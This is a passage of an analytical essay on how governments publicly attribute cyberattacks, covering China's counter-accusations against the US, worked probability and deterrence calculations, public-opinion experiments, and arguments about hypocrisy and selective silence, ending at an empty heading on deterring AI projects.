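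The first part of Lin's reply is wrong about the hacking tools, since the Americans had published a good deal of evidence for those, and has some merit only on the question of who ordered the attacks. His complaint about Washington's silence seems fair. According to Rescana, when China made the accusation in 2025, the US Embassy did not address it and talked about Chinese hacking instead. Both governments had responded to an accusation with a counter-accusation. In another English version of Lin's remarks, Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), he claims that the United States has not responded to any of the cases China has disclosed, which is broader and harder to check.

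Lin had given a similar reply six weeks earlier, after the United States and Paraguay said that hackers linked to China had broken into Paraguayan government systems. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026) reports that he accused the United States of systematic cyber attacks around the world and urged other countries not to act as its accomplices. He did not accuse Paraguay of hacking.

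### NightEagle and China's AI companies

In the Global Times article on Lin's reply, an unnamed cybersecurity expert also told Feng that NightEagle, a group active since at least 2023, was one of several hacking groups operating from the United States. It mainly targeted Chinese companies and institutions working on semiconductors, quantum technology, defence and AI, including large language models. In one case it stole emails from important accounts at a single organisation for nearly a year. As China's AI industry grew, the expert said, NightEagle began to attack sectors that were adopting large models.

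Feng's article contains no malware, server addresses or named victims, and its expert is anonymous, so readers cannot judge how he or she knows. Some earlier support comes from the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, which in July 2025 described NightEagle as a group that broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers. QiAnXin placed the group in North America partly because the hackers worked between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time, which in winter is 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. in New York. But Chinese staff are at home during those hours and least likely to notice an intruder, so a careful hacker in any country might choose them. Even a group that keeps New York hours may not work for the US government.

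It is therefore fairly credible that the group exists and possible that it is North American, but its connection to Washington is unproven. The claim about AI companies is plausible, since the United States treats Chinese AI as a national security issue and intelligence agencies spy on such issues. The claim would also suit Beijing, because American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of illicitly copying American AI models. The Chinese government would have a strong counter-accusation if an independent firm confirmed the attacks, but for now it has only a newspaper interview and one company's analysis.

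### Did Western omission cause this?

SentinelOne dates the start of China's media campaign to the months after July 2021, when the United States, Britain and the EU jointly criticised China over the hack of Microsoft Exchange servers and other conduct. Digital Watch's *SentinelLabs* describes the campaign as a response to that accusation. Fan's essay, published six months before the university case, comes close to a prediction when it says that a state that others constantly accuse "will grow increasingly resentful and eventually erupt".

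This supports the view that Western accusations helped provoke the Chinese ones, but it gives much less support to the idea that Western silence about Western operations did. The 2021 joint statement angered Beijing because it accused China. Beijing would have had nearly as much reason to retaliate if Belgium had also named Britain over Belgacom, or if European governments had named the United States over Stuxnet. The exchange with Paraguay supports the same conclusion. Paraguay has no known record of hacking China, and Lin responded to its accusation by denouncing the United States, though Washington's involvement in the case makes this an imperfect test.

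Other causes fit the timing at least as well. 360 accused the CIA in 2020, more than a year before the joint statement, and the Chinese participants in the Carnegie study had said their country's earlier silence was partly due to its weaker ability to trace attacks. China's security industry has grown since then, and relations with Washington have worsened. The FSB made its claim during the war in Ukraine, when Russia had reason to embarrass the United States regardless of any Western hypocrisy.

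Western silence has still helped Beijing make its accusations. According to SentinelOne, Chinese reports up to 2023 consisted largely of old American secrets, which could pass as revelations partly because the US government had never confirmed them. Silence also lets Lin say that Washington does not answer, which is his strongest argument. But his complaint is mostly that the United States will not answer for its own hacking, and only indirectly that its allies fail to condemn it. If an ally publicly attributed an operation to the United States, the charge of double standards would be harder to sustain against that ally. Beijing would still have its reasons for making accusations, and a Chinese spokesman could quote the ally to support them.

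## Whether audiences believe a one-sided accuser

A Chinese spokesman who complains of American double standards is addressing other countries as much as Washington, and giving them a reason to discount American accusations. How far they should do so depends on whether they suspect the United States of staying silent about allies or of accusing rivals carelessly. Experiments, mostly on Americans, show that people can also withdraw their support from an accuser without deciding that the accusation is false.

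### What an accusation should do to belief

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a particular rival of the accuser carried out a cyber operation. The accuser then names that rival. To judge how much the accusation should change that estimate, the observer needs to know how often the accuser names a rival when that rival is guilty, and how often it does so when the rival is innocent.

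Suppose an accuser names 80 percent of guilty rivals and 20 percent of innocent ones, and an observer initially puts the chance of guilt at 30 percent. In 100 such cases, the accuser would name 24 of the 30 guilty rivals and 14 of the 70 innocent ones. Since 24 of the 38 accusations would be true, an accusation should raise the observer's estimate to about 63 percent.

If the accuser instead names 60 percent of innocent rivals, it makes 42 false accusations alongside the same 24 true ones, so an accused rival has only a 36 percent chance of being guilty. The observer learns little from the accusation, because the accuser would probably have named the rival even if it were innocent.

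The damage also depends on what the observer thought beforehand:

| Chance of guilt before the accusation | After it, if the accuser names 20 percent of innocent rivals | After it, if the accuser names 60 percent of innocent rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 31 percent | 13 percent |
| 30 percent | 63 percent | 36 percent |
| 70 percent | 90 percent | 76 percent |

People who already suspect the rival will believe even a careless accuser. Carelessness hurts the accuser's credibility most among people who have some suspicion but no firm view.

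The figure would be 63 percent whether the accuser named every guilty ally or none, because the calculation doesn't involve allies. Western governments' silence about Stuxnet is therefore no reason to doubt their accusation over WannaCry, unless it is evidence of how they treat rivals.

An accuser's silence about its allies might make its accusations less believable. An observer might think there is an 80 percent chance that an accuser is careful (naming 20 percent of innocent rivals) and a 20 percent chance that it is careless (naming 60 percent). An accusation then raises the chance of guilt from 30 to 55 percent. Suppose the observer then learns that the accuser kept quiet about five allied operations that became public. If careless accusers always keep quiet about allies and careful ones do so half the time, the chance that this accuser is careless rises from 20 to 89 percent, and its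 accusation raises the chance of guilt to only 38 percent. (This treats the five silences as independent, which exaggerates the effect.) But if careful accusers keep quiet just as often as careless ones, perhaps because they need an ally's intelligence, the silences are no evidence of carelessness, and the chance of guilt stays at 55 percent.

A government's silence about its friends' operations makes its accusations against rivals less believable only if people think it also lowers its standards for accusing them. The public record gives that suspicion limited support, since Jon Bateman looked for false American attributions for the study by Levite and colleagues and found none. In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff writes that the one-sided record gives people reason to doubt how representative the accusations are, which leaves open whether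 each accusation is true.

Omitting guilty allies does far more harm to the value of silence as evidence of innocence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an ally of the accuser carried out an operation, and the accuser says nothing. If the accuser treated allies as the careful accuser treats rivals, its silence would lower that estimate to about 10 percent. If it names a guilty ally once in 50 cases and never names an innocent one, the estimate stays just under 30 percent. When Venezuela blamed the United States for the attack on its state oil company in December 2025, silence from Washington's allies could not help to clear Washington, because they would probably have kept quiet whether or not the charge was true. This also hurts innocent allies, because their friends' silence cannot help to clear them.

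The same habit makes a rare accusation against an ally very persuasive. If the accuser names one guilty ally in 50 and one innocent ally in 1,000, its accusation should raise an observer's belief that the ally is guilty from 30 to about 90 percent.

### Whom Americans believe

Real audiences seldom know how often an accuser is right, so they have to judge a claim by who makes it. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) used survey data and two experiments to study how Americans judge claims about who was behind a cyberattack, and how support from party politicians, intelligence agencies and independent experts affects their confidence in a claim and their wish to retaliate.

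Democrats and Republicans gave different survey answers, particularly about the threat from Russia. In the experiments, however, supporters of both parties reacted similarly when independent observers endorsed an attribution, and both trusted independent experts much more than the intelligence community. Democrats did seem to answer strategically when asked to link an attribution to retaliation, apparently because they didn't want to endorse a proposal by President Trump. Leal and Musgrave conclude that the partisan gap looks more like a show of party loyalty than a sincere disagreement about the facts.

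The preference for independent experts is awkward for governments. On this evidence, Microsoft's support probably did more than Bossert's appeal to classified material to convince Americans that North Korea was behind WannaCry. But survey respondents were told that the experts were independent. Many real experts have ties to Washington, and people who knew this might trust them less. The experiment was not designed to test that.

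Agreement between politicians matters more for whether people support a response than for whether they believe the accusation. In an experiment run after the Russian hacking of 2016, Kreps and Das (*Warring from the virtual to the real*) found that agreement between the two parties on the culprit consistently affected support for retaliation. A president may therefore convince people of who is responsible and still fail to win support for a response.

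In *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, the political scientist Schulzke worries more about the period before any official attribution. He thinks research has treated attribution too much as a technical problem for officials and neglected how it confuses the public. People dislike not knowing who is behind a threat, but a confident attribution can take months, as it did after WannaCry. In the meantime they have little evidence of their own, so they depend on the few politicians and officials quoted in the media, and they tend to blame a familiar enemy.

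Schulzke expects the effect to be stronger for cyberattacks than for bombings, because the evidence is harder to grasp and victims can often hide the incident. The delay also makes it hard to hold politicians to their early claims, and there is more room for partisanship because responsibility is spread across many agencies. Explanations in which a small group acts in secret also have the same form as conspiracy theories. He fears that audiences who hear many of them without seeing the evidence will become more inclined to conspiratorial thinking.

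His argument draws on psychology and media research, but he did not test it on people reading about a cyberattack. It also seems to conflict with Leal and Musgrave's finding that partisans respond alike to experts. Both could be right if people follow their politicians at first and listen to experts later, but testing that would require surveying the same people several times in the months after an attack.

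There is better evidence that Americans treat suspected allies and suspected rivals differently. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler tested how certain the public must be about the culprit before it supports an economic, diplomatic or military response. They gave 2,025 Americans a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between scenarios whose details vary at random. Less certainty meant less support, and Shandler told Georgia Tech that voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation after every attack. People gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they gave it to rivals. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans.

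The difference may not reflect prejudice about guilt. Respondents who read that investigators were, say, fairly sure an ally was responsible may have believed it and still not wanted to punish a friend. Either way, an American government that spares its allies by staying silent is doing roughly what many of its voters would do, and it has little to fear from them.

### When the accused answers back

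In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. The United States and the European Union condemned it. Russia told them to drop their double standards, recalling that in 2013 the Bolivian president's plane had been made to land in Vienna because of a false report that Edward Snowden was aboard. Chow and Levin (2024), in *6+1 Questions*, call this kind of counter-accusation "whataboutism" and summarise their experiments, which found that it works, at least on Americans.

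In the first experiment, in August and September 2021, 2,452 American adults read two stories set in 2027. In one, US intelligence discovered that a foreign government had secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in squalid and violent detention centres and planned to deport them. The accused country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories, the US government criticised the country and promised to punish it.

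The country then declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards. Some participants read about similar American conduct in recent years, such as interference in at least 23 elections since 2000. Others read about similar conduct from decades earlier, or about American torture of terrorism suspects, which had nothing to do with the charge. The table compares each counter-accusation with a refusal to comment:

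| What the counter-accusation was about | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent American conduct | 18 points lower | 10 points lower |
| Similar American conduct decades ago | 13 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Unrelated American conduct (torture) | 7 points lower | No significant change |

Chow and Levin got much the same results when they used the denial as the baseline. The old examples dated from the 1930s to the 1950s, yet they did Washington most of the harm that the recent ones did. Stuxnet is far more recent, so it is unlikely to have lost its force as a counter-accusation.

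Chow and Levin expected a friendly country to be more persuasive than a hostile one, but it was not. Approval fell by 21 points when the reply came from Russia and 22 when it came from Germany. Support for sanctions fell by 12 points with Russia and eight with Germany. The effect was smaller for Turkey, possibly because participants knew that it had taken in many Syrian refugees. Chow and Levin's explanation is that Americans learn something about their own country from the reply, so it matters little who makes it. If so, Beijing's unpopularity in the United States does not protect Washington from Beijing's counter-accusations.

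The experiments did not test whether people still believed the accusation. The stories presented the foreign government's misconduct as established fact, and the questions were about approval and punishment. In the arithmetic above, a participant could leave the chance of guilt unchanged and still think that the United States had no business complaining. What Chow and Levin call credibility accounted for nearly 32 percent of the lost approval, but they measured it by asking whether the criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, so it reflects trust in the government's motives. A weaker sense that the United States was the right country to police others accounted for about 12 percent, and a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent for about 5 percent. In their written explanations, participants who had read about recent American conduct were more likely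 to mention hypocrisy, and one wrote "Pot calling the kettle black."

The experiment differs from real disputes over hacking in two ways that probably make the effect look larger. First, in each story, independent fact-checkers had confirmed the counter-accusation. China's charge about the National Time Service Center has no such confirmation, so it should do less damage than one based on the Snowden files. Second, the counter-accusations were about what the United States had done itself. The experiment did not test a government that had kept quiet about a friend's operation, which people may judge less harshly.

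In January 2022, Chow and Levin tested possible US government replies to a counter-accusation on another 3,200 Americans. Dismissing the counter-accusation as a distraction did not help in either story. In the election story, neither did claiming better motives or saying that policy had changed. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of accepting refugees recovered 8 points of approval, and admitting fault while describing improvements recovered 11.

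Covert hacking resembles election interference more than it resembles the treatment of refugees, which suggests that admitting to Stuxnet would win back little support. That may be too pessimistic. In the refugee story, the spokesman said the government had investigated complaints and taken steps to improve conditions. In the election story, he said only that it had reviewed its policies and was committed to democratic values, which is barely an admission. A government that described a particular operation and explained what it would no longer do might regain more support, but the experiment offers no evidence about that.

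### Criticism from a friend

Accused governments are an audience too, and they may listen to a friend when they would ignore a rival. In the University of Chicago interview *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman says that countries shame one another over human rights most often where it is least likely to work, and that the criticism can make abuses worse.

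Her earlier research with Erik Voeten helps explain why. They studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human-rights records and can make recommendations. Every UN member is reviewed, and must say publicly which recommendations it accepts. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations and rated their severity from one (praise or a request for minimal change) to three (a demand for different conduct). Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest and 56 percent of the most severe.

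Politically close countries were more likely to take part in each other's reviews, and gentler when they did. Terman and Voeten measured closeness by how similarly two countries vote at the UN. Reviewers one standard deviation closer to the country under review made recommendations 0.13 points milder on the three-point scale. Recommendations from formal military allies were only 0.04 points milder.

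Governments also heeded criticism from friends more, but only in the sense that they were more willing to accept it. With the subject and severity of the recommendation held constant, the same step in closeness raised the likelihood of acceptance by six percentage points, and by eight for the most severe recommendations. Countries were also more willing to accept recommendations from a reviewer that sold them weapons. A formal alliance made a clear difference only when Terman and Voeten left voting similarity out of the analysis, probably because allies tend to vote alike. The results for foreign aid were inconsistent.

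Their explanation is that a government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as an attempt to damage its reputation, but a friend has little to gain by speaking and something to lose. A friend's criticism is therefore a credible sign that it cares about the issue and that the relationship may suffer. The earlier calculation, in which a rare accusation against an ally was very persuasive, is similar but concerns whether outsiders believe the charge. The accused government already knows whether the charge is true, and it learns from the criticism how seriously its partner takes the matter.

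A six-point effect is modest beside the 40-point gap between the mildest and the most severe recommendations. Friends may also consult each other beforehand and recommend what the other government already means to do, a possibility that controlling for subject and severity does not remove. And because every country is reviewed in turn, a friend can criticise without seeming to single anyone out. If Belgium had accused Britain over Belgacom, it would have seemed to single Britain out. But if the results apply to hacking at all, Britain would have found a Belgian accusation harder to dismiss than a Russian or Chinese one. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, so acceptance does not show that criticism changes what governments do.

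The review also showed how little praise from friendly governments can be worth as evidence. When Tunisia came up in 2008, 64 countries spoke and more than 50 used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. Less than three years later, mass protests drove Tunisia's president from power. The friendly speeches would have badly misled anyone who took them as evidence about the country, and anyone who knew how friends behave in these reviews would have learned nothing from them. In the same way, nobody can learn from an ally's silence whether Britain or the United States has hacked a particular network. Allies do sometimes criticize each other, though. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 cases in which a military ally made a recommendation of the most severe kind.

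### The audiences nobody has asked

Almost all the experimental evidence comes from the United States. Leal and Musgrave, Kreps and Das, Jardine and colleagues, and Chow and Levin all questioned Americans. Shandler (2023) collected 21,238 responses in the United States, Britain and Israel, but studied which attacks people call cyberterrorism and did not ask whether they believe accusers. All three countries are also either among the usual accusers or friendly with them.

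Research on China tends to study what people hear. Wang and Hsu (2025) describe how authoritarian governments take a main adversary that citizens already dislike and exaggerate its role in an international crisis. At the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, the official news agency Xinhua published six commentaries in a row accusing the United States. Many Chinese readers may therefore start out thinking that American guilt is likely, as many Americans do about Chinese guilt. If either public started out 70 percent sure of the other country's guilt, a careless accuser on its own side would leave it fairly convinced. The Chinese contributors to the Carnegie and Shanghai study were far more sceptical of American accusations, but they were a handful of specialists, some at institutes close to the government, and cannot represent the public.

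The most important gap concerns countries that are neither accuser nor accused, such as India, Brazil or Indonesia. Their governments have to decide whether to join a joint statement, and their citizens hear Washington and Beijing accuse each other. They are more likely to be moderately suspicious, which is when an accuser's reputation matters most. Chow and Levin suggest studying third countries that observe these exchanges, and publics outside the West. Their American results may not apply there, because counter-accusations worked partly by contradicting Americans' good opinion of their own country. A Brazilian who never held that opinion has less reason to think worse of the United States after hearing about Stuxnet, and may already trust it less as an accuser.

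None of these studies tested omission by itself either. A researcher could do so by giving people in several such countries the same accusation against China and telling half of them that the accuser had kept quiet about a similar operation by an ally. The researcher would need to ask everyone both whether China was guilty and whether the accuser deserved support. If only the answers about support differed between the two groups, that would suggest that people consider the accuser hypocritical but still believe the accusation.

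## Whether one-sided accusation weakens restraint

Even if everyone believes an accusation, it may restrain nobody. The accused will hold back next time only if it expects to do worse by crossing the line than by respecting it. Failing to make warranted accusations and making unwarranted ones both change that comparison.

### When an accusation restrains

Suppose a government would gain 3 units by crossing an agreed line, for example by damaging another country's power grid. If publicly accused, it would lose 10 units through sanctions, reduced trade or damaged standing. Its accusers name it 60 percent of the time when it has crossed the line and 10 percent of the time when it has not, because investigators sometimes blame the wrong country. If the government crosses the line, it can expect to gain 3 and lose 6, a net loss of 3. If it complies, it can expect to lose 1 to mistaken accusations,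 so complying is the better choice.

More generally, an actor holds back when

The threat of accusation is enough to restrain a state if the expected harm from crossing the line is at least as large as the gain. That expected harm is the harm an accusation would do, multiplied by how much crossing the line raises the state's chance of being accused compared with complying.

The left-hand side is the part of the penalty that the actor can avoid by behaving well. In the example it is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is more than the gain of 3.

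Suppose the accuser sees the government as a rival and names it 70 percent of the time when it is guilty and 50 percent of the time when it is innocent. The rival faces more accusations than before, but its avoidable penalty falls to 2. It expects to lose 5 by complying and 4 by crossing the line, so it crosses. Now suppose the government is an ally, and its friends name it 10 percent of the time when it is guilty and never when it is innocent. Its avoidable penalty is 1, so it also crosses.

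Failing to accuse an ally can also undo a rival's restraint, even if the accuser treats the rival fairly. If the ally is racing ahead with a dangerous weapon and nobody objects, the rival has more to gain by building one too, say 6 units instead of 3. A fair accusation that imposes a penalty of 5 would outweigh a gain of 3 but not a gain of 6.

| Who is deciding | Chance of accusation if it crosses the line | Chance if it complies | Avoidable penalty | Gain from crossing | Outcome |
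|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state facing an even-handed accuser | 60 percent | 10 percent | 5 | 3 | Holds back |
| A rival that the accuser over-accuses | 70 percent | 50 percent | 2 | 3 | Crosses |
| An ally that the accuser spares | 10 percent | 0 percent | 1 | 3 | Crosses |
| A fairly treated rival whose competitor races unchecked | 60 percent | 10 percent | 5 | 6 | Crosses |

The numbers are invented, and the last row applies only where one state's conduct makes the same conduct more valuable to another, as in an arms race. Spying on a telephone company mostly doesn't have this effect. Britain's hack of Belgacom, for example, hardly made Russian hacking more useful to Russia. Silence about an ally's espionage is therefore less likely to weaken a rival's restraint than silence about an ally's weapons.

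An accuser could make up for over-accusation by punishing harder. If the over-accused rival lost 15 units per accusation instead of 10, its avoidable penalty would rise to 3, just enough to deter it. But it would then expect to lose 7.5 units even if it behaved perfectly, so it would have reason to depend less on the accuser's trade and approval, and the next accusation would hurt less.

Selectivity can also directly reduce the cost an accusation imposes on the accused. The even-handed accuser in the first row still restrains the rival until that cost falls below 6. It might fall that far if other countries believed the accusation but refused to join sanctions because they thought the accuser a hypocrite. Chow and Levin found that counter-accusations reduced Americans' support for sanctions by about 10 points, but nobody has measured how much such a loss of support benefits the accused.

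### The blame game

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, built a formal model of the choices that both attacker and victim make. In their blame game, an attacker gains G from an attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker. Vulnerable attackers lose an amount l if they are blamed. Others lose nothing, perhaps because nobody can trace the attack to them convincingly or because the victim has no suitable way to retaliate. Some victims know which kind of attacker they face, and others have to guess.

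A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it, because the victim gains from doing so. If the victim knows the attacker is not vulnerable, it blames the attacker only when the harm from staying silent, N, is greater than the harm from blaming, c. Silence harms the victim mainly through public anger that it has done nothing. Blame harms it because it looks weak if it accuses without punishing, and the attacker may hit back.

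A victim that has to guess whether its attacker is vulnerable to blame should accuse it if it puts the chance above (C − n)/(g + C). Here g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is what it loses by making a futile accusation, and n is what it loses by staying silent. If C is 6, n is 2 and g is 4, the threshold is 40 percent. If public anger doubles n to 4, the threshold drops to 20 percent. Governments under pressure therefore make accusations with less confidence that they will work. Edwards and colleagues think growing pressure explains why the United States blamed Russia for the 2016 election hacking, even though President Obama doubted that shaming would have any effect on Moscow.

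In the model, if the victim would accuse only when it knew enough, a vulnerable attacker holds back when k, the chance that the victim does know enough, is greater than G/l. This is the same as k × l > G, the earlier rule without any false accusations. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10, the attacker holds back if it thinks the chance that the victim will know enough is above 30 percent.

An attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from better attribution and can deter attacks only by reducing the attacker's gains or increasing the harm it suffers from blame. Their equations imply that this is slightly too strong. A vulnerable attacker that doubts whether the victim can identify it will stop once k rises far enough, so a reputation for good attribution has some value.

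The model can explain silence about allies without assuming favouritism in judging the evidence. Belgium did not want to punish Britain over Belgacom, and had good reason to fear the consequences of speaking out. In the model's terms, Britain was not vulnerable, and c was greater than N. An alliance can make its members invulnerable to one another, and the model's prediction for invulnerable attackers is bleak.

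Stuxnet is a less convincing example. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran's initial failure to blame anyone would have been rational if it believed the United States and Israel were not vulnerable. A simpler explanation is that Iran did not know about the worm until 2010. Their Syrian example is better. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria almost certainly knew who had done it but did not accuse Israel, because an accusation without retaliation would have shown its weakness.

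Edwards and colleagues leave out the case in which a victim blames a state that it knows to be innocent, so their model covers only part of over-accusation. They do consider honest mistakes, where the victim blames the wrong state after a third party's attack or an accident that looks like an attack. The wrongly accused state may then retaliate, which can end a peace that both sides wanted to keep.

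They also warn about unequal skill at attribution. A state that cannot identify its attackers, and doubts that they are vulnerable, is an easy target. It has little to lose by attacking first, so they think the situation becomes more stable if both sides get better at attribution. Something similar may be true of a state that identifies its attackers correctly but cannot get anyone to take its accusations seriously. Its skill would be of little use, because its accusations would do the attacker almost no harm.

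### Whether naming has restrained anyone

Accusations may do almost no harm to any accused state. *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr 2020) lists deterrence among the goals of public attribution. But according to *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (Finnemore and Hollis 2020), a sharp increase in naming has not obviously produced much shame, and accused states deny the charge or decline to comment and carry on as before. *Cyber legalism* (Kello 2021) calls this the West's "punishment problem". If a state gained 3 units from an offense and lost only 2 from being accused, it would still come out ahead, even if the accuser caught every offender and never made a mistake. One-sided accusation would then not weaken restraint, because accusations would not have produced any in the first place.

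The best counterexample is the theft of commercial secrets. Edwards and colleagues cite newspaper reports from 2015 and 2016 that Chinese espionage against American companies had fallen steeply after the US indicted five Chinese officers in 2014. They suggest that China may have been vulnerable because the exposure came at an awkward time for it, but they also allow that indicting individuals may have had little effect on the hackers or their government. The two governments were also negotiating about cyberspace in 2015, so the indictment was at most one cause of the decline. The United States said it did not engage in this kind of theft itself, so its accusation was relatively consistent. If any accusation has restrained a rival, it is this one, although a single case cannot show that consistency was the reason.

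Finnemore and Hollis treat accusation as a broader practice than naming and shaming, one that can help build norms even when the accused feels no shame. When a government accuses another, it claims that some conduct is out of bounds. Other governments may repeat the claim, reject it or ignore it, and over time their reactions show which conduct most states are prepared to condemn. On this view, an accusation against Russia over attacks on Ukraine's power grid is partly addressed to governments that have never attacked a power grid but may one day want to.

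One-sided accusation weakens shared norms of restraint more than it weakens any single attempt at deterrence. If governments condemn attacks on power grids only when their rivals carry them out, other states may conclude either that such attacks are wrong or only that attacks on the accusers' friends are wrong. Only the first conclusion gives a state outside the alliance a reason to hold back. Finnemore and Hollis add that accusers seldom invoke international law, which makes the second conclusion easier to draw because the accusation does not specify a rule that would also bind the accuser. All UN members accepted a written framework of cyber norms in 2021, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* concludes from experience since 2015 that agreement alone is not enough.

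### Hypocrisy and American power

*Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) presents an essay by Farrell and Martha Finnemore, who argue that the United States needs hypocrisy because its leadership depends partly on other countries accepting the rules it promotes, and it cannot always follow those rules itself. Allies overlooked the gap between its words and its deeds because they benefited from American power and feared retaliation. Rivals pointed it out, but few people found them credible. The documents leaked by Edward Snowden officially confirmed what experts had only suspected, which made the gap harder for allies to overlook.

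Farrell and Finnemore's main example is hacking. They write that before the leaks, American officials were planning a campaign to press China over its cyber espionage, perhaps ending in indictments, and China avoided calling out American hypocrisy to protect the relationship. After the leaks, China had every reason to answer back. Farrell and Finnemore concluded that the leaks had forced Washington to abandon its campaign.

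That conclusion did not hold for long. Seven months later the United States indicted the five Chinese officers, and by 2017 it was leading coordinated accusations against North Korea. The expectation that China would answer publicly has held up better, though Beijing did not begin making detailed accusations of its own until 2022. Exposure seems to have made accusations politically riskier without stopping them.

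Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, in a reply printed in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014), objected that exposed hypocrisy changes very little. Germany was angry about the tapping of Merkel's phone, he wrote, but not angry enough to leave NATO. He quoted Robert Gates, who had said as defence secretary that governments deal with the United States because it is in their interest, not because they like or trust it. Farrell and Finnemore answered that in Brazil, public anger over American spying on the state oil company pushed President Dilma Rousseff to curtail relations she would have preferred to protect. In the comments on the post, Farrell described their claim as a bet that the public in some countries would stop politicians from returning to business as usual.

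Both sides are partly right because they are considering different decisions. Cohen is right that countries rarely abandon an alliance over hypocrisy. But joining a sanctions package or a joint accusation is a much smaller decision, and a government can decline with few consequences. The cost term in the calculation depends on many such small decisions, and governments may stop joining these efforts long before any of them leaves NATO.

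In a later essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore partly defend staying silent about allies' offences. Hypocrisy let American presidents pretend not to know about important allies' bad behaviour. Farrell and Finnemore think a world in which the United States refused to work with any government that did wrong would be unworkable and probably dangerous. They also reject the opposite extreme, calling a world in which the United States gave up all its ideals "cowardly and vicious". If a government quietly tolerates an ally's offence, others can at least still invoke the rule.

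Critics who charge a government with hypocrisy may not be helping the rule either. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* argues that such charges do less to uphold principles than to direct attention back to the powerful state and whether it is consistent. The calculation partly supports this. An accuser can stop being hypocritical by naming its allies too, or by naming nobody. If it names nobody, the chance of accusation is zero whether or not a state complies, so the avoidable penalty is also zero and every state with something to gain breaks the rule. Farrell and Finnemore considered a version of the second option in 2013, in which Washington would admit to acting out of self-interest. They rejected it because other countries would follow the example.

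### When silence protects a rule

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing a violation can do more harm than staying silent, for two reasons. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, states that learn others are breaking a rule may conclude that the rule matters less than they thought and that breaking it would do little damage to their reputation. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns of a dangerous violation breaks the rule in self-defence.

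One formal model has three states. State A may secretly violate a rule, an enforcer finds out, and state B knows only what the enforcer publishes. The enforcer should publish if exposure will make A stop, because B then has nothing to fear, or if B would comply anyway. It should hide the violation only if A will not stop and B would break the rule too after learning of it.

The following example uses invented values for nuclear weapons, the subject of the case studies. Suppose an arsenal is worth 3 to state B, plus another 4 if state A also has one, and B loses 5 by breaking the rule against building one. If B knows that A has a bomb, B builds its own, because it gains 7 and loses 5. If B is unsure, it builds one only when it thinks the chance that A has a bomb is more than 50 percent, because 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. So if B's estimate is 30 percent, an enforcer that knows about A's bomb prevents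 a second arsenal by keeping quiet.

Carnegie and Carson tested the idea using declassified American documents about nuclear programmes after 1967. They report that US leaders concealed violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to provoke others, and otherwise shared what they knew to reassure other states and organise punishment. The evidence is unusually direct, since the documents record what officials expected to happen. But it covers only one government and one kind of weapon, and states face much stronger pressure to copy a neighbour's nuclear weapons than its hacking.

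Silence of this sort need not be selective in the sense used here. An enforcer following Carnegie and Carson's model would hide a rival's violation as readily as an ally's if the consequences of exposure were the same. In practice, it is hard to tell this kind of silence from the selective kind. Farrell and Finnemore list the United States' tacit acceptance of Israel's nuclear weapons as an example of hypocrisy, but it would also fit the model if Washington thought it could not reverse the programme and feared that Israel's neighbours would respond. However, a government can easily persuade itself that an ally's programme is irreversible when it does not want to apply the pressure that would reverse it.

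Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge limits to their argument. B knows that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, so it grows suspicious. If its estimate of the chance that A has a bomb rises from 30 to 60 percent, B builds its own, which the enforcer's silence was meant to prevent. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less freedom to choose which violations it reveals might reduce this problem. They also note that publicity makes little difference when states already assume that violations are common, so their argument gives little support to official silence about Stuxnet after 2012, or about espionage between allies, which governments already take for granted. The argument is stronger for new rules, since they think rules are probably most fragile when new. Their model also excludes false accusations, so it offers no defence of over-accusation.

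In his book *Secret Wars*, Carson makes the related argument that states intervene covertly in foreign wars, and conceal one another's covert activity, to keep the wars limited (interview with Carson, *Austin Carson*, E-International Relations, 2019). The blame game suggests why this could work. While an attack stays secret, the victim's public does not demand a response, so N stays low and the victim can choose not to respond. If someone reveals the attack, N rises and the victim may have to retaliate when it would rather not.

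Mutual silence limits how far a single attack can escalate but does not discourage the next one, because an attacker that can count on its victim's silence does not risk its reputation. A government that wants fewer attacks may therefore decide to accuse the attacker publicly, while one that wants to keep attacks from escalating into war may decide to stay silent, and each may be right given its goal.

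### Deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage

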